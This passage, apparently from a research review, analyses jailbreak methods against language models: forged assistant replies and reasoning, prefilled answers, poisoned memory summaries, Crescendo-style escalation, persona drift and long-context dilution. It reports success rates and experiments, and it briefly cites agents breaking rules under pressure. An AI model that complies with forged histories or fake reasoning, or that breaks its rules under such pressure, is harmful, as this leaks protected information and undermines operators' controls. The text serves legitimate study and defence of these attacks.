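The model's real reply can give an attacker material that wasn't in the false reply they wrote. With the codeword, the tester doesn't know the answer and can only write an offer. For harmful requests, Miao and colleagues similarly limited the false reply to a general outline, and the attack still averaged a success rate of 89.1%. Hao and colleagues found that final answers scored slightly higher for harm than the history before them and were not close copies of it.

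### Separating authorship from wording and topic

A false reply puts words under the assistant's label, but it also introduces the topic, describes it in a certain tone and makes the final request sound like a follow-up. To measure the effect of false authorship alone, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change only who appears to have written it.

Of the four studies, Response Attack comes closest to doing this. Miao and colleagues tried several versions with one attempt per request, which is why the first figure here is lower than their main result:

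| What the model receives | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reworded request, false reply and follow-up, each under its normal role | 78.7% |
| The same text in a single user message, with no role labels | 74.8% |
| False reply and follow-up, without the first request | 75.6% |
| Original request in place of the reworded one, with a false reply written to match | 57.2% |
| Reworded request alone | 48.5% |
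| False reply cut down to a bare agreement to help | 40.5% |

Moving everything into one user message lowered the attack's success rate by only about four percentage points. If the model complied because of the assistant label, removing the label should have lowered it far more. The effect varied by model. Success fell from 69.0% to 56.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 79.0% to 69.0% on GPT-4o, but rose by one point on GPT-4.1.

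Wording made a much bigger difference. The reworded request succeeded almost half the time with no false history. On GPT-4.1, going back to the original wording cut the full attack's success rate from 78.5% to 20.0%.

The false reply and the follow-up together added about 30 points to the reworded request. Miao and colleagues removed both at once, so the gain can't be credited to the reply alone. A false reply that only agreed to the request did worse than no false reply at all, which doesn't fit well with the theory that models simply keep their promises. This may be partly because the follow-up then referred to an answer that wasn't there.

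CHASE also suggests that wording matters. Hao and colleagues kept the method of transferring the history but changed how they produced it. Success fell to between 15% and 22% with histories from one rival jailbreak, and to between 30% and 68% with histories from another, although all of these histories carried the same false claim of authorship. According to Hao and colleagues, the less successful ones were obviously harmful, and the target models refused to continue them. However, the final message in CHASE also forbids the model to refuse, and the study does not measure how much that instruction contributes to the success.

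The Dialogue Injection Attack provides the least evidence about the effect of authorship. When Meng and colleagues removed the false system text from one version, success on Llama 3 8B fell from 57.1% to 1.0%. Removing the promises never to refuse instead lowered it to 36.5%. On Gemma 2 9B, neither removal lowered success by more than four points. A false system message is a false instruction from the operator, so the result on Llama 3 8B is as much evidence about the effect of false operator instructions as about the effect of false replies.

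The main experiments in all four studies also lack the control described earlier for telling poisoning from distraction. Here, that control would be a harmless reply of the same length.

### When style counts for more than the label

Role labels may also have had little effect in Response Attack because the pasted reply read like one of the model's own, so the model still treated it that way.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models represent the source of a text. They put the same web passages under five role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only how the labels affected the activations. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning before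 it answers.

The classifiers gave the reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's, so the style of the text affected the classification more than its label did.

Ye and colleagues wrote false reasoning in a model's own style, concluding that a harmful request was acceptable, and put it in an ordinary user message. On a set of 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time on three GPT-5 models. Without the false reasoning, the success rate didn't exceed 4% on any of the six models. Absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 63%. In the shop, a similar attack would be a customer's message containing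 a passage that sounds like the assistant's private reasoning and concludes that the codeword is no longer secret because it is raining.

When the researchers rewrote the false reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the models were responding to more than the argument. A similar experiment on Response Attack would keep the facts in the false reply but write them the way a customer would. A sharp fall in success would mean that apparent authorship matters after all and that the model infers it from style. If success stayed about the same, the attack would depend mostly on the reply's content.

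### Prefilling: writing the start of the answer

When a caller inserts a false earlier turn, the model still writes the start of its next reply, so it can open with a refusal. Prefilling removes that option because the caller writes the reply's opening words.

The probability of any reply can be split into two parts:

P(reply) = P(opening | request) × P(rest of reply | request and opening)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the shop's assistant would begin a reply with "The staff codeword is" only once in 10,000 times, but after those words would say "heron" 90% of the time. If the model writes the whole reply, the chance of this result is 0.0001 × 0.9, or about 1 in 11,000. If the caller supplies the opening, the first factor no longer applies and the chance is 90%. The caller has skipped the point at which the model would usually have refused, though the model is no more likely to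 start such a reply itself.

Prefilling therefore directly tests the shallow safety alignment described earlier, in which training mostly affects the first few tokens. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested it on 50 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used 179 harmful requests and 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each, and counted an attack as successful only if two guard models both classified the reply as giving substantial help.

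Every model was vulnerable. With all the openings available, the attack success rate was close to 100% on nearly all of the large recent models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7, and 75% on the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. This measure favors the attacker, since one success in 115 attempts was enough. When Struppek and colleagues gave the models the same number of attempts without prefilling, most produced harmful answers much less often, although one version of DeepSeek-R1 still did so for 83% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

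Opening with a general agreement to help had an average success rate of 19.6% across six large models, compared with 47.1% for an agreement that named the request. Response Attack also found that a general agreement worked poorly, so in both settings the false text seems to work better when it is already about the subject of the request.

When the prefilled words went at the start of the reasoning, several models that reason before answering wrote harmful material there and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted this as a success, which makes sense for a model on someone's own computer, where the user can read everything. The attack succeeded only 25% of the time against GPT-OSS 120B, apparently because the model used its reasoning to check the request. When the attack left it no reasoning before the answer, success rose to at least 99%. However, skipping the reasoning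 also made the model less capable for the attacker, lowering its score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of opening.

### Which products let someone write the history

| Product | Earlier assistant replies | Start of the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| A chat website or app | The service supplies them | The model writes it |
| A programming interface | The caller can usually write them | The caller can write it with some providers and models |
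| A business's chatbot built on such an interface | The business's software supplies them | The business decides |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computer | The user can write them | The user can write it |

Russinovich and Salem attribute the Context Compliance Attack to interfaces that accept whatever conversation history the caller sends. They propose that providers store the history or sign it so they can detect changes. Neither measure does much to protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls the software that would check the history.

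Whether a customer can edit the conversation history of a business's chatbot depends on where the history is stored, which the chat window doesn't show. If a garden shop's server stores the conversation, a customer can add only new messages. If the shop's web page stores it in the customer's browser and sends it back with each new message, the customer can edit the assistant's replies before they reach the model.

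Meng and colleagues argue that ordinary chat websites are also vulnerable, because a user who knows a model's chat template can type text that imitates the markers between turns. This works only if the website converts the typed markers into real control tokens, so that the model receives what looks like several turns rather than one strange message from the user. In their main experiments, they ran open models through local software and reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so their success rates do not show that the method works on commercial chat websites. The findings on style suggest that blocking typed markers is worthwhile but not sufficient, since a false reply can have an effect without them.

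### Saved memory and automatic summaries

A false history can also come from records the product keeps. Some assistants have a feature, usually called memory, that saves notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. Software for long sessions may replace the oldest turns with a summary when the context window is nearly full. The model then reads an account of what people said instead of their words.

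Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that she is the new manager and asks for the codeword. The assistant refuses. The conversation moves on to ferns for a few hundred messages, and the software then summarises the early part as "The customer is the new manager and is interested in ferns." The summary states her claim as fact and leaves out the refusal. The original exchange is no longer in the context, so the model can't check the summary against it. If she asks for the codeword again, the history now supports her claim to be the manager.

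Deleting the message that introduced the false statement doesn't delete the copies in summaries or memory. The next summary will draw on the first one and may repeat the statement. If the software also saves the statement to memory, it can appear a month later in a new conversation where nobody has claimed to be the manager.

A statement can also gain authority when the software saves and reuses it. The customer made her claim under the user label, but if the software puts saved notes in the system message, the claim reappears under the label that models learn to trust most. The claim could also come from a supplier's web page that says this customer is a member of staff, and a note based on that page would remain after the page had left the context.

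This kind of poisoning works only if the software stores the false statement and brings it into a later conversation, and the model then acts on it. If the chances of these three steps were 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the previous step succeeded, the attack would work 6% of the time. An experiment that starts with the false statement already in the context would measure a 30% success rate. Both figures are useful, but only the 6% describes the risk from an attacker who has to get the statement stored first.

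*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on the last step. It uses 32 invented cases about groups such as a community choir and a history society. The questions include who said what and whether someone gave permission to disclose information. The model receives the original record and a summary that contradicts it. The experiment compares labelling the summary as a summary with removing it before the model reads anything.

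The pilot keeps the true record alongside the false summary, which makes it harder for the summary to mislead the model than in many real sessions. In the shop example, the customer's original claim and the assistant's refusal are both gone. The pilot also uses a model with only half a billion parameters and supplies the false summaries ready-made, so it is not designed to measure how often a deployed assistant would write one.

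## Real conversations that move step by step towards a refused request

An attacker can also poison a conversation in which the model wrote all of its own replies. The attacker sends a series of acceptable messages, each building on the model's previous answer, and needs only an ordinary chat window to do so. Because the attacker doesn't have to edit the history, storing or signing it on the provider's server offers no protection.

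Suppose the garden shop's assistant has been told not to reveal the staff codeword. A customer asks what sort of word makes a good codeword. The assistant recommends something short and memorable, and mentions that this shop uses the name of a bird. It still hasn't revealed the codeword. The customer asks whether the bird visits garden ponds. The assistant says it does, and describes a tall grey bird that stands in shallow water and catches fish. The customer then asks what that bird is called.

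By itself, the last message is a question about birds that the assistant ought to answer. "Heron" gives away the codeword only because of the assistant's two earlier replies. A filter that checked the customer's messages one at a time would have no reason to block any of them.

### Crescendo

Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named this kind of attack Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The conversation opens with a general question about the subject. Later messages refer to what the model has just written and ask for a little more. The researchers compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

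They first ran the attack by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. They made up to four attempts at each of ten tasks on each model, and failed at only one task, on Gemini Ultra. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and sent it again, so the conversation history contained the model's real replies but left out most of its refusals.

GPT-4 then wrote the attacker's messages for 50 tasks from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Each task got ten separate conversations of up to ten rounds, and GPT-4 also judged the results. The table compares Crescendo with many-shot jailbreaking and with PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single message.

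| Attack, 2024 | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least one success in ten | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98.0% | 82.6% | 100.0% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86.0% | 35.4% | 88.0% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76.0% | 33.0% | 80.0% |

Russinovich and colleagues ran a small experiment on Llama 2 70B to see what each turn contributes. They wanted the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They first asked about the history of English swearing, then about one particular word, and finally for a paragraph using that word, which they referred to as "it". They measured how likely the reply was to open with "Sure", which usually leads to compliance.

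| Messages sent | Chance of a compliant opening |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last identifies the word instead of saying "it" | Under 1% |

The paper takes the last row to show the advantage of using the model's own output over stating the task. But the last two rows share the same history, so the model had just as much earlier compliance to be consistent with in both. They differ only in how plainly the final message said what the user wanted. The comparison covers one example on one old model and measures only the first word of the reply, but it bears directly on why such attacks work.

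### Echo Chamber

NeuralTrust, a company that sells protection for products built on language models, announced a related attack in June 2025. In its *Echo Chamber* (2025), early messages contain harmless-looking hints, the model's replies develop them, and later messages ask the model to expand on parts of those replies. According to SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease*, Crescendo's questions lead the model towards the prohibited answer, whereas Echo Chamber never tells the model what answer to work towards.

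The company reported success rates above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. Most successful attacks took only one to three turns.

These figures need caution because the company sells a defence and its report is inconsistent. The company names five models, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini families, but also says it tested two. It reports 200 attempts per model, but eight categories with two sets of hints and ten attempts each come to 160.

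The company's later paper, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), is more careful and reports much lower success rates. It covers tests on seven models: GPT-4.1 and its mini version, GPT-5 mini and nano, and three Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. It compares Echo Chamber with Crescendo and with DAN, a well-known single-message jailbreak.

| Category | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
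|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and terrorism | 55.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Hacking | 50.0% | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| Manipulation and fraud | 50.0% | 66.7% | 14.3% |
| Misinformation | 25.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| All 12 tasks | 45.0% | 28.6% | 9.5% |

Each category rate is based on about 20 results, from three tasks per category tested on seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, judged them and was one of the targets. The rate for misinformation fell from about 80% in the announcement to 25% here, but the models and tasks had changed too, so the drop isn't evidence that the attack became weaker.

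The table also doesn't show which attack is better. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn attack may beat another because it has better messages, better rules for when to retry or change direction, or simply more attempts.

### A conversation as a sequence of states

Li and colleagues, whose study of state-dependent safety failures appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tried to describe what changes as such a conversation goes on. They write each turn in two steps:

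rₜ = M(Hₜ₋₁ + pₜ)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + (pₜ, rₜ)

Here pₜ is the message at turn t, M is the model, rₜ is its reply and H is the history. The plus sign means adding text. In the first line, the reply depends on the whole history as well as the new message. The second line adds that reply to the history, so it affects every later turn. In the shop, the description of the tall grey bird starts as r₂ and is part of H₂ when the customer asks for the bird's name.

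They assume a hidden state, zₜ, behind the visible history. Some states lead to refusal and others to compliance, with a boundary between them, and a conversation is a path through these states: z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. An attack succeeds if the path crosses the boundary into compliance, even if no single message would have moved the model across on its own. The hidden state is a tool for interpreting results, and the attack itself changes only the text.

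Their test procedure, STAR, has two stages. The first rewords the request more mildly and introduces an expert character with a respectable reason to discuss the subject. In the second, another model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes the next messages based on the target's replies and on scores from GPT-4o, which rates each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The attack succeeds if a reply scores 5 within seven turns.

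STAR also replaces any refusal in the history with a harmless reply that the target model never wrote, so it falls somewhere between a real conversation and the false histories of the previous section.

### How it compares with static tests

The table gives success rates on 50 HarmBench requests. The first three attacks are static, meaning they put everything in a single message. GCG adds an optimised string of characters, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides it in computer code. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan and carry out a conversation.

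| Attack | Form | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | One message | 12.5% | 3.0% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | One message | 39.0% | 3.0% | 18.7% | 36.0% |
| CodeAttack | One message | 70.5% | 39.5% | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| Crescendo | Conversation | 46.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| X-Teaming | Conversation | 94.3% | 67.9% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| STAR | Conversation | 94.5% | 74.0% | 89.0% | 85.5% |

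STAR also reached 96.1% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li and colleagues conclude that models that look robust to isolated prompts can fail as a conversation builds up. The best conversations beat the best single messages on every model in the table. But GPT-4o was hardly robust to the single-message CodeAttack, which beat Crescendo on that model by more than 24 points. STAR also had scores to guide it and could retry. A later section considers whether several turns beat the same number of separate attempts.

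Removing parts of STAR helps show how much the history contributes. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the full procedure succeeded 94.0% of the time against Llama 3 8B. Removing the accumulated history lowered success the most, by 25.5 points, but the attack still succeeded about 68% of the time. Removing retries lowered success by 19.7 points, removing the assigned role by 17.8, and removing the milder wording by 11.6.

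In another test, the researchers kept the final message fixed and changed the earlier scenes. The model complied less often when those scenes were shuffled or shortened. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, especially late in the conversation or in place of the first scene. The researchers conclude that how a conversation reaches the request matters, as well as what it contains. But shuffling also makes the story confusing, which might itself reduce compliance. And the model complied more often when they kept only the last scene than when they kept the last two, which is hard to explain if every turn pushes it further in the same direction.

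### Movement away from refusal

Li and colleagues also measured activations along the refusal direction, but only in Llama 3 8B. The projection, meaning the strength of the signal along that direction, was as follows in the model's final layer:

| Point in the conversation | Projection |
|---|---|
| Original request, sent directly | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.0081 |

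The signal falls at every step, which the paper calls a monotonic drift, but about 94% of the fall happens in the first turn, when STAR introduces the milder wording and the role. The researchers' map of the activations shows the same pattern, with one large jump into the region associated with compliance and then short steps within it. They accept that safety can fail without gradual erosion.

They link the jump to the assigned role. When the text introduced a named expert, the activations at the name became much more informative about whether the model would eventually comply. They think the name makes the model switch to answering as that character would. But this is an association, and the character comes with a professional setting and a respectable motive, either of which could matter more than the name.

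The low projection is also hard to interpret because the text being measured has changed, and a mildly worded message should produce a weaker refusal signal than a blunt one. The paper notes that innocent technical discussions and creative writing have low refusal signals too. And an attack can work without a near-zero signal. X-Teaming succeeded 85.5% of the time on the same model, close to STAR's 89.0%, even though its conversations kept a clearly positive projection.

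### Whether escalation itself helps

If the model moves towards compliance gradually, a conversation that escalates should work better than an equally long one that doesn't. *SoK*, by a different group (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), tested this in two ways.

First, they compared gradual escalation with asking directly and with repeating the refused request in slightly different words. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and escalation 71%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%. The number of messages can't explain the gap between repetition and escalation. But the comparison isn't neutral, because repetition fills the history with the model's refusals, and STAR's tests suggest that earlier refusals make further refusals more likely.

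Their second test avoids that problem. They asked a fixed number of related questions before the harmful request. These questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild or came in random order.

| Model | Steadily more harmful | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
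| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |

Escalation did at least as well as both alternatives on every model tested, all of them old, but it did much better than both only on Llama 3. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked just as well as escalation.

Newer models may fail differently. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round, before there was any conversation history to build on. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first and then complied in the second round. Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an attack can succeed in a multi-turn test without relying on earlier turns.

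### Consistency with earlier replies

According to one explanation, a model that has taken one step tends to keep going. Once the shop's assistant has said that the codeword is a bird, it keeps acting like an assistant that gives hints.

There is good evidence that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, either "Yes" or "No", and measured the effect on the second:

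coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

If the log-odds of answering "Yes" were 1 after a first "Yes" and −0.5 after a first "No", the coupling would be 1.5, and the chance of answering "Yes" would be 73% after "Yes" and 38% after "No". In every model, removing a single direction from the activations left at most 17% of the coupling. Removing a random direction left most of it.

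But pushing the activations along this direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 14 to 49% of questions in three instruction-tuned models, so the effect isn't simply a tendency to repeat a yes. Because the questions were harmless, the result also doesn't show that earlier answers can overcome a trained refusal.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closer to that. It found that an agent's first decision to follow or break a rule tended to persist. In one setting, a DeepSeek agent that had followed the rule kept following it in the next turn 25% of the time if it had faced no pressure, and 95% of the time if it had resisted verbal pressure from a manager. After a neutral prompt, a Kimi agent that had broken a rule corrected itself 62% of the time if it had done so without pressure, but only 20% of the time if cost pressure had led it to do so. Commitment would explain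 this, but so would selection, since the runs in which an agent resists a manager may be the ones in which it was most inclined to follow the rule to begin with.

### An adopted persona

Another explanation is that the model stops behaving as its usual self. The shop's assistant may have started acting as a quiz host, who is supposed to give clues.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had the models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded their activations:

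Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation when playing other characters

A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its normal persona. Pushing it away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities. The further a model had moved from that end into a role in the first turn, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer in the second, though correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 leave most of the variation unexplained.

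This fits STAR, which assigns a role and reports a sudden change, better than it fits Crescendo. Lu and colleagues found that practical questions, how-to requests and coding kept the models close to their default persona, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. A Crescendo conversation of factual questions would apparently keep the model in its usual role as a helpful assistant that explains things.

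### Intent spread too thinly

The remaining explanation is that no single turn is harmful enough to trigger a refusal. The customer never asks for the codeword, so the shop's rule never seems to apply.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested automated Crescendo attacks, which move step by step towards a refused request. They used Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the model's activations when it produces harmful text. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original and 54.2% on the hardened version. The same training had cut the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%.

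Researchers trained classifiers on single exchanges to tell harmful from harmless replies by the model's activations, then applied them to the final harmful replies from five successful Crescendo conversations. They kept each reply the same but varied how many earlier turns the model could see. The earlier turns apparently led the model to represent the same words as less harmful. The classifiers usually labelled less of a reply as harmful when more turns were visible, and much more of it when a blunt request replaced the conversation.

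Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, seem to contradict this. They studied Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on three small models, and found that harmful and harmless conversations generally became easier to tell apart from the activations over successive turns. The direction that separated harmful from harmless conversations had little in common with the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. They conclude that the model represents the harm but does not connect it to refusal.

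The two results can both be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's reply, using classifiers trained on single exchanges, whereas Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and got their clearest results from a direction learned from whole conversations. A long conversation could leave a trace of harm that differs from the one safety training taught the model to refuse. The later messages may also be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge, which would make them easier to classify regardless of the history. Their results are correlations, so they don't show that the model uses this information.

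### Experiments that would separate them

The three explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one part of a successful conversation:

| Change | Consistency | Persona | Thinly spread intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute the model's earlier replies to someone else | Success falls | Little change | Little change |
| Hold the activations near the default assistant | Little change | Success falls | Little change |
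| State the goal openly in the last message | Little change | Little change | Success falls |

Bullwinkel and colleagues came close to making the first change by putting the whole Crescendo conversation into one user message, without assistant labels. The activations hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. Preventing the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies had mixed effects, and made little difference in some conversations. These results count against consistency as an explanation, but the replies still sounded like the model's own, and the previous section showed that style can matter more than labels. Rewriting the replies in a customer's voice would be a stronger test.

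For the second change, Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a persona by keeping activations within a normal range, as a later section describes. Running the same test on a Crescendo conversation with no assigned role would show whether persona matters there too.

The swearing experiment on Llama 2 made something like the third change, and the chance of a compliant opening fell from 99.9% to under 1%. This result and the work on Llama 3 8B make thinly spread intent the best-supported explanation for Crescendo, although the evidence comes from a handful of conversations with old models. Persona probably also contributes when the attacker assigns a role.

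Inserting a refusal into a conversation makes later refusals more likely, which fits two explanations. The model may be staying consistent with its earlier refusal, or the refusal may signal that the subject is harmful, which would counter the effect of spreading harmful intent thinly across turns.

It is also unclear whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it and complies anyway. An experimenter could test this by strengthening either the harm signal or the refusal signal in the model's activations during conversations where the attack succeeds. If strengthening the harm signal restored the refusal, the model had probably failed to detect the harm. If only strengthening the refusal signal did, the model more likely detected the harm, but the detection failed to trigger a refusal.

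## Long harmless text and long reasoning that weaken refusal

In contextual distraction, the added material can be an article about ferns, a chapter of a novel or a logic puzzle. It doesn't need to include a false reply, an example of an assistant breaking a rule or a leading question. The request itself can be as blunt as one the model always refuses when it appears alone.

### How a long text takes attention from a request

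A language model uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token affects what it writes next. It gives every token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, Σ adds up the terms for every token in the context, and τ (tau) controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In the simplest form of dilution, each new token adds a term to the sum, so the existing tokens lose weight unless their scores rise.

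Suppose a customer's request for the codeword is 10 tokens long, and exp(z/τ) is 20 for each of those tokens but only 1 for each token of an article about ferns. Ignoring the rest of the context, the request gets this share of the attention:

| Length of the article | Share on the request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 16.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.0% |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.2% |

An article about codewords would probably score higher than one about ferns. If each token scored 3 instead of 1, a 10,000-token article would reduce the request's share of the total to 0.7%.

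Real models compute attention in many separate units called heads, and a head that focuses sharply on the request may lose very little to dilution. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes dilution from two other problems. A head may confuse distant positions and attend to the wrong passage, or the model may find the right passage but not use it properly.

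In the shop example, the article dilutes both the request and the rule about the codeword. A trained refusal has no such rule to dilute, but the model still has to recognise from the context that someone has asked for something it should refuse.

### Harmless text on the same subject

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested this on 80 harmful requests from HarmBench. They combined each request with long, harmless text that a model had written on the same subject. The text didn't contain the answer. In the shop example, this text would be an essay on the history of codewords that never mentions "heron".

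They compared the results with many-shot jailbreaking and with PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a single message. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge whether each reply fulfilled the request.

| Model | Request alone | With related text | Many-shot | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% | 15.3% |
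| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 41.3% |

The increase on Llama is large, but the increase on Gemini is only about five requests out of 80 and the fall on Mistral about three, so either could be chance. On Mistral, asking directly worked better than all three attacks, which makes the added text's lead over the other two attacks less impressive. All four models date from early 2025 or before.

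Shah and colleagues also considered an attacker who can afford only a certain number of tokens. Such an attacker can send a short request many times or a long one a few times:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N = B ÷ (100 + L)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, N is the number of attempts, B is the budget in tokens, L is the length of the added text in tokens, and 100 is the typical length of a request. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best length for the added text was 1,000, which allows nine attempts instead of 100. With 50,000 tokens, it was 10,000, which allows about five attempts instead of 500. A few long attempts could beat hundreds of short ones if some requests almost never succeed without added text, because repeating those requests would achieve little. The calculation leaves out the resources needed to write the added text.

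### Fewer refusals without more harm

On Mistral, refusals became less common as the text grew longer, yet harmful success fell slightly. Shah and colleagues detected refusals by their stock phrases, so a reply could count as a non-refusal without giving any harmful help, like the wrong codeword in the first section. If every successful reply is also a non-refusal, then:

success rate = non-refusal rate × share of non-refusals that fulfil the request

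Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a short request 40% of the time and gives the right codeword in 90% of its other replies, for a success rate of 54%. After a very long article about ferns, it refuses only 10% of the time but gives the right codeword in just 58% of its other replies, so the success rate is 52%. In the rest of those replies, it might summarise the article or guess "pelican". The assistant refuses far less often after the article, but the customer is no more likely to get the codeword.

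A low refusal rate can mean either that the model has started complying with harmful requests or that it no longer identifies what the user wanted.

### Where the request is placed

The same study placed the request at different points in 20,000 tokens of text. On Llama-3.1-8B, both non-refusal and harmful success fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning to the end. On Qwen2.5-7B, non-refusal was highest when the request was between a quarter and halfway through, but harmful success was lowest there. The model apparently failed to detect the request in that range, so it neither refused nor complied. It detected the request at the end of the text and refused more often.

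Simple dilution can't explain these differences, because the text was equally long each time and the request always made up the same share of it. The distance between the request and the start of the reply did change. Shah and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to nearby tokens, and that safety training usually shows a refusal straight after a request. The second suggestion fits the short training examples described in the first section. A model that has learned to refuse immediately after a request may refuse less reliably when thousands of tokens separate the request from the reply.

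Position also mattered for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. In tests of a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o, attacks succeeded more often when the harmful goal was near the beginning of the prompt than when it was at the end. This held for direct requests and for several kinds of jailbreak.

### Whether the text has to be relevant

On Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in this test, related text increased jailbreak success far more than random web-page code did. Shah and colleagues think the model pays attention to related text and largely ignores the rest, which fits the attention formula. But web-page code differs from an essay in format as well as subject, so an essay on an unrelated subject would have been a better comparison.

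This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' success with meaningless filler on Llama 3.1 models. Their malicious instruction may partly explain the difference, and length may too. With continuous prose, most models had a first weak point between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and attack success then fell until the late rise near the maximum. Two researchers testing the same filler at different lengths could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it works.

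### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as a search engine or a social media account. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that any failure would be due to the padding, not the task's difficulty. They also tested harmless versions of the tasks to measure how much ability the model had lost.

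These are the results with random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Refusal of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit |
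| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Stayed very high |

According to the paper's abstract, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell to about 10% with 200,000 tokens, but according to the main text it halved, which would leave it at about 40%. Either way, an attacker would have gained nothing, because at that length the model couldn't complete the harmless tasks either, even though its advertised limit was two million tokens.

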